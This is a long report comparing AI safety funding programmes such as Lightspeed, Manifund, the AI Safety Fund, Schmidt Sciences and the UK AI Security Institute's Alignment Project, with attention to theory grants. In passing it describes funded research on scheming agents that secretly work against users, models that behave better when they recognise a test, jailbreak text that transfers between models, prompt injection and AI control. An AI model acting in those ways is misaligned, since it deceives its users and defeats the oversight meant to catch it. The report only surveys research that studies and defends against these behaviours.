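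Fifty of the 95 entries are listed under a person's name instead of an organisation's. They total $3.87 million, or 40% of the round, and half of them were for about $51,000 or less. Three of them cover more than one person's work: the litigation project, an alignment conference ($187,500) and the "Campos Safer AI Project" ($325,800). The other 47 total $2.95 million. Few of these people could have applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund directly, since it almost always pays through a registered charity.

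Four of the grants look like core theory.

| Recipient and title | Recommended | First tranche | Second tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | $438,000 | $55,000 (cancelled) |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | $203,200 | $66,000 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 | $56,000 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | $85,400 | $15,000 |
| Total | $1,128,600 | $936,600 | $192,000 |

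Excluding Orthogonal's second tranche, the four received $1.07 million, or 11.7% of the $9.17 million. That is more than double core theory's highest share in any Survival and Flourishing Fund round, which came in 2025. Lightspeed's largest recommendation was to Orthogonal.

The table still gives the purpose of the three individuals' grants as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement", so only the titles are known. Jha's title is enough to classify the grant as theory. Payor's is not, but his grant was probably for theory too, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported him two years later for work on the foundations of formal verification. Hebbar's "cognition theory" could mean several things. Counting only Orthogonal and Jha gives $538,000, or 5.9%. The table's entries for "Fox Agency Research" ($32,500) and an "Agency Foundations Hackathon" ($9,000) might also count as theory.

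Grants for mixed theory added about $600,000. More than half, $339,900, went to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit that combined policy work with mathematical alignment research. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague received $231,500 and Timaeus $29,400.

The four core theory recipients received 16.5% of the first tranche and under 5% of the second. The evaluators seem to have ranked them near the top and funded them close to what they could use, and the later money went mostly to applicants further down the lists. Core theory did well at Lightspeed because a few evaluators valued it and had enough to spend, although no donor had set money aside for it.

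### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed never ran another round. Habryka later explained that it was short of money, more for the work of making grants than for the grants themselves. Each of the five evaluators had received $20,000, and the round had taken about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He thought regular rounds would need about $500,000 a year to run, around 5% of what the one round gave away.

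No donor paid for this, and Open Philanthropy was by then withdrawing from Lightcone. Lightcone was also handing out millions of dollars while the bankrupt FTX was suing it.

The four theorists therefore had no second round to apply to. Payor is the only one of them among the core theorists that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025.

### How a Manifund grant is made

Manifund made its AI safety grants without funding rounds. Under its regranting programme, a donor gives money to Manifund, a registered charity, and either chooses among the experts on its list or lets Manifund choose. Each expert, called a regrantor, has a budget they can spend without asking a committee.

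A regrantor usually finds a grant by talking to someone who needs money, or by noticing a proposal on the website, where anyone may post one. The regrantor then publishes an explanation of why the project deserves support. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, that the project is real and that it fits the charity's mission. They can refuse for any reason but say they will mostly defer to the regrantor. After approval, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could get money from recommendation to bank account in under a week when it had to.

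Individuals and, after some checks, companies can receive grants, but political campaigns cannot. Regrantors may support projects they advise, subject to closer scrutiny, though Manifund's later rules generally stop them from paying their own salaries.

Manifund publishes who gave each grant, who received it, how much it was, and why it was made. It does this so that outsiders can criticise decisions and donors can judge regrantors by their records. Publicity also helps recipients raise more money. When regrantors funded the first stage of what became Timaeus, other donors could see who had backed it and why, and its co-founder Jesse Hoogland thinks this helped bring in later grants.

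One reader of the 2023 announcement pointed out that the policy is harder on people with rare names. If a funding request for, say, medical expenses stays online, it will appear in every search for them, while a person with a common name loses little. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders.

### Budgets from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 an anonymous donor picked five well-known regrantors and gave them up to $400,000 each, $1.4 million in all. Manifund chose another eleven, many with no history of making grants, and gave them about $50,000 each from a $400,000 pool.

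The better-known group was less active. According to Manifund's review of the year, its five members started only five grants, while the other eleven regrantors started eleven. The famous regrantors were busy, and $400,000 was not enough to get them to make time for grantmaking. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was the exception, with nine grants. Much of the large pool went unspent until the last weeks of December, when three regrantors recommended so much at once that the money ran out, and Manifund had to turn down two projects it would otherwise have approved.

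The 2024 figures are unreliable. Individual budgets add up to about $1.575 million, which does not match the stated total of $1.4 million, according to an automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Funding Program*. For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and announced ten regrantors with $100,000 or more each, though thirteen eventually took part.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* has the programme's full record. Since 2023 its regrantors have made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, to 201 projects. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of these grants and $2.0 million of the total.

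Three of the ten regrantors announced for 2025 do not appear in the list of that cycle's grants. Two others, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (about $450,000) and Joel Becker of METR (about $350,000), together directed about 40% of the money.

### Where the 2025 money went

Seventy-two of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, and paid for things like a trip to a conference or a few months of a software project. But ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 42% of the money granted.

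Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most money. Five regrantors gave it $365,000, including $200,000 from Nanda, who had invited it to apply. Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, got $150,000, all from Becker. Lightcone Infrastructure got $135,000 from four regrantors, two of whom said one reason was that the usual funders would not support it. Together these three projects received a third of the cycle's money.

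Theory received $175,000, or 8.8%, if mixed grants are included.

| Project | Amount | Regrantors | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal research and interventions | $80,000 | Larsen, Mangla, Kidd | Mixed |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | $40,000 | Larsen | Core |
| PIBBSS | $25,000 | Leech | Mixed |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | $15,000 | Ngo | Core |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | $10,000 | Leech | Core |
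| Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | $5,000 | Ngo | Core |

Core theory received $70,000, or 3.5%, and Forethought alone received five times that amount. The three smallest grants are in the core theory group only because of their titles.

The largest theory-related grant went to Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, who study a problem in decision theory. Suppose two copies of the same AI must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its own choice causes, so it will refuse, since it can't change the other copy's choice. But identical copies will choose the same way, so if each takes that into account, both cooperate and do better. This cooperation is called "acausal" because neither copy influences the other.

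According to Manifund's *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, the three applicants worry that ordinary training pushes AI systems towards causal decision theory, and that a system that has adopted it will make sure its successors do too. They proposed both theoretical work and experiments on language models.

Their first progress report describes a different balance. They had spent much of the time on a dataset that measures how well language models reason about questions with no checkable answer, such as philosophical ones, and had drafted some explanatory articles. They had not yet drawn on the money, which was to pay Cooper's salary, because their organisational arrangements were still unsettled. They wrote that the grant had still been useful because it let them plan a move to the same city.

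The world-models grant went to Thane Ruthenis, who works in the agent foundations tradition. He wants to build an AI's knowledge of the world separately from anything that acts on it. He first needs a mathematical definition of a well-structured world model, then an algorithm that produces such a model from data, a proof that the algorithm does nothing else, a version fast enough to run, and finally the code.

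In an update on Manifund, he called the first step probably the hardest and said he hoped to finish it in 2027. He gave himself a 50% chance of having the whole theory by the end of that year and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He admits that there is no outside measure of his progress. He also says the plan could fail because the fast version might need a new mathematical idea on the scale of deep learning, and nobody would know where to look for it.

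Both grants depended on Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who spent $80,000 of his $100,000 budget on them. Larsen did not expect Ruthenis's project to end up mattering, but it was cheap, few people were doing anything like it, and it would matter a great deal if it worked. He also thought that most grantmakers would find it hard to assess and pass on it. He worried that the acausal work might make no progress, or that progress might even do harm, but he knew that Good Ventures would not fund it.

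This is a good argument for regranting, but the programme's weakness is that a single regrantor supplied almost half of the money for theory. Nanda and Becker had by far the most to spend and supplied none of it.

### Manifund's own verdict on its grants

In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Jesse Richardson, who had just joined the programme as an employee, picked three past grants that he thought suited it and three that he thought did not. He described his opinions as low-confidence. The review is not independent, but it is unusually candid for a funder, and it names the grants he considered a poor fit.

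In 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave Hoogland and his colleagues $143,200 to find out whether singular learning theory could explain how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Hubinger, the main backer, had mentored Hoogland, so he knew things about him that an application would not have shown. The team became Timaeus, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $426,000 for it later that year.

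The other two successes were smaller. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, got $37,000 when it was running on $35,000 a year. An annual survey of alignment research got $9,000, and more donors followed.

The three poor fits were much bigger: $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, $250,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a website of essays, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organisation. The center's own director, Dan Hendrycks, made the website grant, which raised the question of why a donor should not give directly to the center. Richardson called the grant a reasonable use of the money, but not a reasonable use of a programme meant to draw on what regrantors know about other people's work. He noted that Epoch AI and SaferAI already had other funders, and worried that the benchmark might speed up AI development and that SaferAI was growing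 too fast. Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, observed that each grant was for at least $100,000, went to an established organisation that already had plenty of money, and came from a single regrantor, who was extremely busy.

Two of the regrantors disagreed. Hendrycks thought it unfair to judge a two-week-old website. Adam Gleave said SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money, so it had fewer options than it seemed to.

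The big grants of the 2025 cycle only partly fit Chen's pattern. Lyptus got a large sum from one person, but it was a young group that needed bridge funding. Forethought and Lightcone were well established, though several regrantors chose each of them, and Lightcone no longer had its main donor.

### A claim that one grant repaid the rest

In 2026 Manifund made a much bolder claim for the programme, saying that Timaeus had merged with another organisation, Resolution, and that the merged group had won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety.

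Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats early donors like investors. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the new grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. By this measure, Manifund's $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had been given in total by then.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not measure what a donor wants to know. The 20% is a guess, and according to the post, much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher at Resolution. The result also values research by how much money it later attracts, so a big funder's mistake would count as a success. Nor does an investor's return show what would have happened without the investment. Richardson was more careful on that point. He thought that Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway,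 and that the regrant had let it start some months earlier. The gain was those months, which may well have been worth $143,000.

Smaller cases are more persuasive because the grant clearly changed what the recipient did. In 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had been unsure whether to ask for the desk and AI model access his experiments needed. Without the grant, he would have spent the time applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund.

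### Quick, personal and small

Becker described the job in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He had expected his large professional network to bring him good projects, but it produced only one of his eight grants. He suspected that $50,000 was too little, since nobody would suggest that he back a talented person to start an organisation he couldn't pay for.

He was also unsure that regranting would work at a larger scale. Each regrantor has a few excellent ideas from personal knowledge, so the first grants look unusually good and later ones are likely to be worse. If he is right, a programme should grow by adding regrantors instead of giving each one a larger budget. The 2023 record supports him, at least in terms of activity.

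He avoided grants that required him to judge whether one line of alignment research was better than another. This rule is sensible for a generalist with $50,000, but it matters more for theory than he may have intended. An application in agent foundations can hardly be judged in any other way, so a programme full of generalists who followed the rule would turn it down every time. Theoretical researchers need a regrantor who has already formed an opinion about their field, as Larsen had.

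The size of the grants is another limit. Chen once estimated that $10,000 covers one or two months of salary. At that rate, the $40,000 for Ruthenis pays for four to eight months of a project that he expects to take years, and in his *Research Agenda* he was already looking for other donors. The Lightspeed grants to Payor and Hebbar were more than six times as large. Manifund decided in days and Lightspeed took two months, but most theorists would presumably have preferred the larger grant, since two months is a short wait for someone who plans to work on a problem until 2028.

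For 2026 Manifund set out to raise between $2 million and $5 million. It has invited well-paid staff at AI companies to become regrantors and put in some of their own money. With $5 million it would give $200,000 each to 15 people who had done well before and $50,000 each to 20 newcomers. With $2 million, according to Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, it would like to offer $50,000 to each person on a long list. With more regrantors, it is more likely that one of them cares about theory. But by Chen's estimate, if that person spent a whole $50,000 budget on one theorist, it would pay for less than a year of work.

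## What did the Frontier Model Forum and Schmidt Sciences pay for?

The AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences each started with about $10 million and spent their first rounds on testing existing AI models, the kind of work that Open Philanthropy was already moving towards. Both choose the subjects first, and researchers apply with projects that fit, whereas a Manifund regrantor can support any project that appeals to them.

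### Who paid for the AI Safety Fund, and who ran it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. That October they launched the AI Safety Fund with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts the combined total at more than $10 million but does not give the companies' share.

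The companies had promised the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models, and the Forum presented the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. From the first day, the Forum intended the money mostly for new evaluations and better red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do.

The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund, so the companies did not hand out the grants themselves. An advisory committee that included experts from AI companies, independent experts and experienced grantmakers helped Meridian. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and the fund promised not to disqualify anyone for criticizing its donors.

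This arrangement lasted less than two years. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. In a notice, the AI Safety Fund listed the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" among the advantages of the change. The fund had received applications for its second round about five months earlier. When the Forum announced the winners, it mentioned a rigorous review but did not name the reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meridian had already chosen the winners.

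### What the AI Safety Fund paid for

The first round of AI Safety Fund grants, in April 2024, was by invitation and covered only methods for evaluating models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would support only research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models.

Two early grants led to finished tests, which the Forum described in June 2025 in *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote 322 questions, some with microscope images, to test whether a model can help someone fix a virology experiment that went wrong. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts covering the steps towards a bacterial weapon, and held the prompts back until reviewers had considered whether publishing them would be dangerous.

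The AI Safety Fund opened its second round to applicants through three requests for proposals (RFPs) at the end of 2024. Its biosecurity *RFP* (2024) and cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and the fund planned to support eight to ten projects across the two. It released a third *RFP* (2024), for AI agents, in December.

| Call | Largest grant | Examples of what the fund wanted |
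|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $600,000 | Tests of whether a model helps conceal work on a weapon; ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Cybersecurity | $600,000 | Tests of whether a model can find and exploit new flaws; forecasts of AI's effect on attacks |
| AI agents and synthetic content | $500,000 | Identity systems for agents; detection of strange behaviour; tests of watermarks on AI-made images, audio and text |

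Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and companies with a social mission could apply. Reviewers considered degrees and publications, but would accept a newcomer who had a well-defined project and, preferably, experienced advisers. All projects had to finish within a year and apply directly to frontier models. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Reviewers also scored each proposal on how easily people could use its results in practice.

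The AI Safety Fund received more than 100 proposals. On 11 December 2025, nearly eleven months after the first deadline, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named eleven recipients of a little over $5 million in total, an average of about $450,000 each.

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting protein-mimicking biological threats with AI |
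| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work by people with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps attackers, probably on industrial control systems |
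| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from agents that operate computers |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming in an agent's outward behaviour |
| FAR AI | Measuring the gap between models' safety and what adversaries can do |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents |

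Seven of the eleven projects concern biology or cybersecurity. None of the titles mentions watermarks or synthetic content, although the third call invited such work. Four recipients are universities, and no grant went to an individual.

None of the eleven is core theory. The Toronto project comes closest, since economists and game theorists have long studied how groups punish people who break rules, but the grant pays for research on language models. The grant conditions alone would have excluded most theorists. For example, someone working on the off-switch problem, which dates from 2015, studies an idealised agent rather than a deployed model and could not promise a usable result within a year.

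The eleven grants seem likely to be among the fund's last. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists only two rounds of grants, and the Forum intends to use the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". According to Manifund, the fund had announced no new grants in 2026 by 1 November and appeared to be winding down. The companies and donors had described the original $10 million as initial funding.

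### Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects

Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to fund research in areas such as AI, astrophysics and climate. Its first AI safety grants, announced in February 2025 in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), went to 27 projects and averaged about $370,000. Grantees could also use computing power from the Center for AI Safety and get free access to OpenAI's models.

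Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, described AI safety as a new science that philanthropists, companies and governments all underfunded. Schmidt Sciences says it supports academics because AI companies, which do most of the safety research on the largest models, have less commercial reason to fund basic research than to improve their products, particularly when the benefits are distant or shared by everyone.

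The programme's first purpose was to find better ways to test large language models. In the *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024), Schmidt Sciences asked what makes a benchmark good at predicting a system's future behaviour, and how a company should choose the score at which a capability counts as dangerous. Companies chose these thresholds by intuition at the time. Schmidt Sciences also asked about contamination, which happens when a model's training data include the questions on a test. The model may then answer correctly from memory, in which case its score is a poor measure of its ability.

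Several grants address these basic questions about measurement. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists two projects on contamination, one of which looks for signs of it inside the model. Others study scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance) and whether tests of how well models combine familiar skills can set an upper limit on their risks. Most of the rest are closer to the AI Safety Fund's work, covering benchmarks, attacks on agents, defences and privacy.

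Zico Kolter's project at Carnegie Mellon falls between the two groups. He wants to know why text that attackers write to make one model ignore its safety training often works on models from other companies too. An answer would help explain what different models have in common and might also lead to defences. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*.

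Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* directory lists about 60 people under AI safety, including those from a later group of grants, and most are university professors. The directory doesn't list employers, but at least five awardees work for non-profits: Chris Cundy and Kellin Pelrine at FAR AI, Owain Evans at Truthful AI, Neev Parikh at METR and Evan Miyazono at Atlas Computing. Some universities won more than one grant. Computer scientists at Illinois received funding for two of the 27 projects, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025).

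Schmidt Sciences now lists five advisers for its AI safety programme, including Ajeya Cotra, who handled Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2023. Researchers can submit proposals only when a call is open.

### Three projects that use mathematical theory

None of the 27 projects is clearly core theory. Judging by their titles, five use enough mathematics to count as possible mixed theory. One of these is about formal verification of software, and another is about formalising defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. At the average grant size, the five would have received about $1.9 million, or 19% of the money. That is an upper limit, since the titles don't show how much of the work is theoretical. The verification project would count as core theory if it concerns the foundations of the subject, as James Payor's research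 does.

Yoshua Bengio's project is the clearest case of theory combined with experiments. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at Mila in Montreal, wants to build an AI that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own. People could use it to check what other AI systems are about to do. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio explains that the failure he fears most is a superintelligent system that is confidently wrong about the harm an action could cause.

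The mathematics addresses that failure by looking for the worst hypothesis that is still plausible. In a simplified version, an AI agent proposes an action, and a checker with three hypotheses about how the world works blocks the action if it has more than a 5% chance of causing serious harm.

| Hypothesis | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
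| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is about 3.6%, so a checker that used the average would allow the action. A cautious checker keeps every hypothesis that is at least a twentieth as probable as the most probable one, and uses the highest chance of harm among them. Hypothesis C just qualifies and gives a 60% chance of harm, so the checker blocks the action. If later evidence cuts the probability of C to 1%, the checker drops it, the highest remaining chance of harm is 2%, and the action can go ahead.

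If the true hypothesis is among those the checker keeps, the real chance of harm cannot be higher than the checker's figure. An abstract on Mila's *Pietro Greiner* page describes a more general form of this result, in which the search for a cautious hypothesis uses the probabilities. But the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis was never on the list, and nobody can write out every hypothesis about the real world or calculate its probability exactly. Bengio's Schmidt project works towards a practical version by deriving the checker from a language model, so it is partly a test of whether the approximation is good enough.

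Another project, "A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models", is named after conformal prediction, a statistical method. A tester collects 99 of a model's answers, scores each for harmfulness, and sets a limit at the 95th-lowest score. If the next answer comes from the same kind of conversation, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it will exceed the limit no more than 5% of the time, however the model works inside.

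The method's weakness is its assumption that the next conversation resembles the first 99. That assumption fails if an attacker chooses the prompt, or if a model recognises a test and behaves better during it. The method therefore gives the least protection in the cases that most worry sceptics of experiments on current models.

The third project, "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games", uses dynamic game theory, which engineers already apply to collision avoidance. In a dynamic game, several players act repeatedly, and each move changes the situation for all of them. For two aircraft, an engineer marks every situation that is a collision, then every situation from which the other aircraft could force a marked one, and repeats the second step until there is nothing new to mark. A pilot who starts outside the marked situations always has a safe move. The difficulty with AI agents that negotiate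 in ordinary language is describing the possible situations precisely enough to mark them.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with more than 15 researchers, to develop the same idea. The Star reported in *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025) that it had $30 million from one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies, Jaan Tallinn and others, about three times what all 27 projects shared. The programme's competitive call was therefore probably not the Schmidts' largest contribution to theory, even if only part of LawZero's work is theoretical. In July 2025 Schmidt Sciences also joined the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government.

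Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowships, a separate and broader programme, also support some alignment researchers. Adam Gleave received one for work on hidden backdoors and unintended misalignment in models, which FAR AI announced in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are also fellows, and both have used game theory to study whether an AI would let people switch it off. Russell and Hadfield-Menell hold university posts, and the directory does not list what each fellowship pays for, so the theory count excludes these grants.

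### The calls of 2026

A second group of grants followed in early 2026, on inference-time compute, the extra calculation a model does while working out an answer. Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects, though Manifund counted 21, and there is no published funding total. Many examine whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer. If it is, people could catch bad intentions by reading it. One project studies whether models behave differently when they believe someone is watching. Only one title, "Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm", looks like core theory, and it could also describe experiments.

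Schmidt Sciences then opened three calls during 2026. The largest, under the programme's new name, the Science of Trustworthy AI, offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million in another, for one to three years. The topics had moved much closer to alignment, and two of them could have supported serious theoretical proposals. The agenda's first section covers models that perform well in training but have learned goals that fail when conditions change. Another part covers overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check, the problem the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021 with the diamond in the vault.

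The terms were harder for theorists to meet. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) ties payments after the first year to how well a project meets the goals in its own proposal, as judged from yearly reports. A team building a benchmark can plan its second year fairly easily, but Thane Ruthenis would have had to promise progress on his world-models project that he could not measure.

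Another call covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The last was a joint call on groups of interacting AI agents, with Google DeepMind, Google.org, the British agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that studies how AI systems can cooperate. The partners offered up to $10 million in total. Grants were for up to $1 million over one to two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invited individual researchers as well as institutions. Schmidt Sciences pays no more than 10% on top of its grants for overheads such as buildings and administration.

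All three calls had closed by August. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on the first two in the summer and on the joint call in the autumn, but by 1 November 2026 it had announced no winners from any of them. Belinsky had left in July for the OpenAI Foundation, and the website listed no successor. His departure may explain the delay, though Schmidt Sciences has not said so. Researchers can still apply for one of up to three $160,000 fellowships for 2027, and those who apply by mid-December will get priority consideration. Alignment is among the preferred subjects.

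### Did company money steer research away from basic questions?

AI companies might fund safety research that helps them release products while neglecting questions with no immediate use. The AI Safety Fund's grants match that pattern fairly well. All eleven recent projects test, monitor or protect the kinds of systems the companies sell, and the first round funded only work on evaluation methods. Schmidt Sciences, which is funded by a family fortune, paid for several projects on questions that no company urgently needs answered, such as what counts as contamination.

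The two sets of grants differ less on theory. The AI Safety Fund supported no core theory among its eleven recent projects, and Schmidt Sciences supported none that is clearly core theory among its first 27. So a funder can pass over theorists even without company money. Schmidt Sciences did have ties to the industry through its founder's career at Google and its help from OpenAI, but a simpler explanation is that it asked for better tests of language models in its first agenda, and researchers mostly proposed those.

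There is little sign that the companies used the fund to avoid unfavorable findings. SecureBio's virology questions could show that a company's model gives dangerous help, and Apollo Research's monitors look for AI agents that secretly work against their users. If the companies influenced the research, they probably did so in October 2023, when they and the other donors chose evaluations as the main focus. Meridian's conflict-of-interest policy and promise of independence could protect the choice among applicants, but the focus on evaluations had already excluded most theorists.

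Tallinn's giving supports this explanation. He contributed to both the AI Safety Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave grants to theorists, including several core ones. One important difference was that the AI Safety Fund fixed its topics before applications came in, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund let evaluators follow their own enthusiasms.

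## What did government AI safety institutes fund?

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, mainly by testing the models that leading companies build. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and others followed. Most do their own research and write guidance for their governments. Only a few fund outside researchers, and Britain's has run the largest alignment funding programme.

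The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It has run three grant programmes: Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Like the AI Safety Fund, it chose its subjects before applications came in, but the Alignment Project's list started with mathematics.

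### Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund

UK AISI announced its Systemic Safety Grants at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The grants were for protecting hospitals, banks, transport and other services that increasingly rely on AI. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the institute received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed them to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. Each winner got up to £200,000 for about a year of work, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

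The winners planned to study AI in judicial decisions, disinformation during security incidents, smart glasses, and safety in hazardous industries. Few of these projects count as alignment research. The project closest to core theory is "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", by the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford. Chang has long argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal.

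Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer would decide it, but usually it doesn't. An AI system that gives each option a single score can't represent this, because any small addition breaks a tie. It will therefore choose firmly when a person would want to stop and think about what they care about.

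UK AISI's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profits in any country. Its main subjects were cyberattacks, misuse of AI, failures in services such as finance and energy, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which left little room for theory. In mid-2025 the institute's *Grants* page listed neither a total budget nor any winners. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition that few funders state openly and that applicants can easily claim to meet.

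### Who paid for the Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million (about $20 million). Its partners included the Canadian institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, and the British agency ARIA. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, had granted for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The 2024 forum post had projected a similar figure. The £15 million was therefore more than the biggest donor had granted for this kind of work in a year, although it would pay for projects lasting up to two years.

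OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute and several private funders joined in February 2026. The total rose to £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The announcements do not break down the rest, so the British taxpayer's share is unclear.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had also founded the industry fund that supported no core theory in its 2025 round. Theorists did much better in this programme, which also received money from the three companies but whose subjects were written by a government institute. Company money does not by itself exclude theory, and much depends on who writes the call for proposals.

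### What the Alignment Project asked for

The call sought research on how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do. Its funding for the second area also covers AI control, which means restraining untrusted systems, for example by monitoring them and limiting what they can access.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists its subjects roughly from most theoretical to most experimental. These are the five at the theoretical end.

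| Area | Main question |
|---|---|
| Information theory and cryptography | What can an AI system hide, and what can it prove about its own behaviour? |
| Computational complexity theory | How much of a stronger system's work can a weaker judge check? |
| Economic theory and game theory | Which rules and incentives lead strategic AI systems to behave well? |
| Probabilistic methods | How can people reason reliably about uncertain or rare outcomes? |
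| Learning theory | What in a model's training decides how it behaves in new situations? |

Reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmarks, training methods and AI control come next. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute said it chose to concentrate on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory* poses specific research questions, several of them about debate, in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge who could not have worked out the answer alone. Researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that some versions of debate produce honest answers in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 1%, a system may still give ten dishonest answers to 1,000 questions, and in a hospital one could be enough to kill someone. The institute asked for ways to keep the error rate low after release and to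 limit the damage from the remaining errors. It also asked whether learning theory could detect that training had stopped too early, because some of the proofs apply only once training has reached an equilibrium.

Another question comes from agent foundations. Some proofs about ideal agents assume a reasoner that treats every possible computer program as a theory of the world, which no machine can do. The institute wanted a narrower set of theories, still favouring simple ones, for which a computer could find the best plan in a reasonable time. It cited Vanessa Kosoy of CORAL. The same document includes several questions about singular learning theory, which Timaeus studies.

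### How the institute chose 60 projects

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of the applications. If all £27 million went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000, or about $600,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended roughly the same amount for Sam Eisenstat, its largest core theory grant of 2025. UK AISI offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project and would consider larger amounts.

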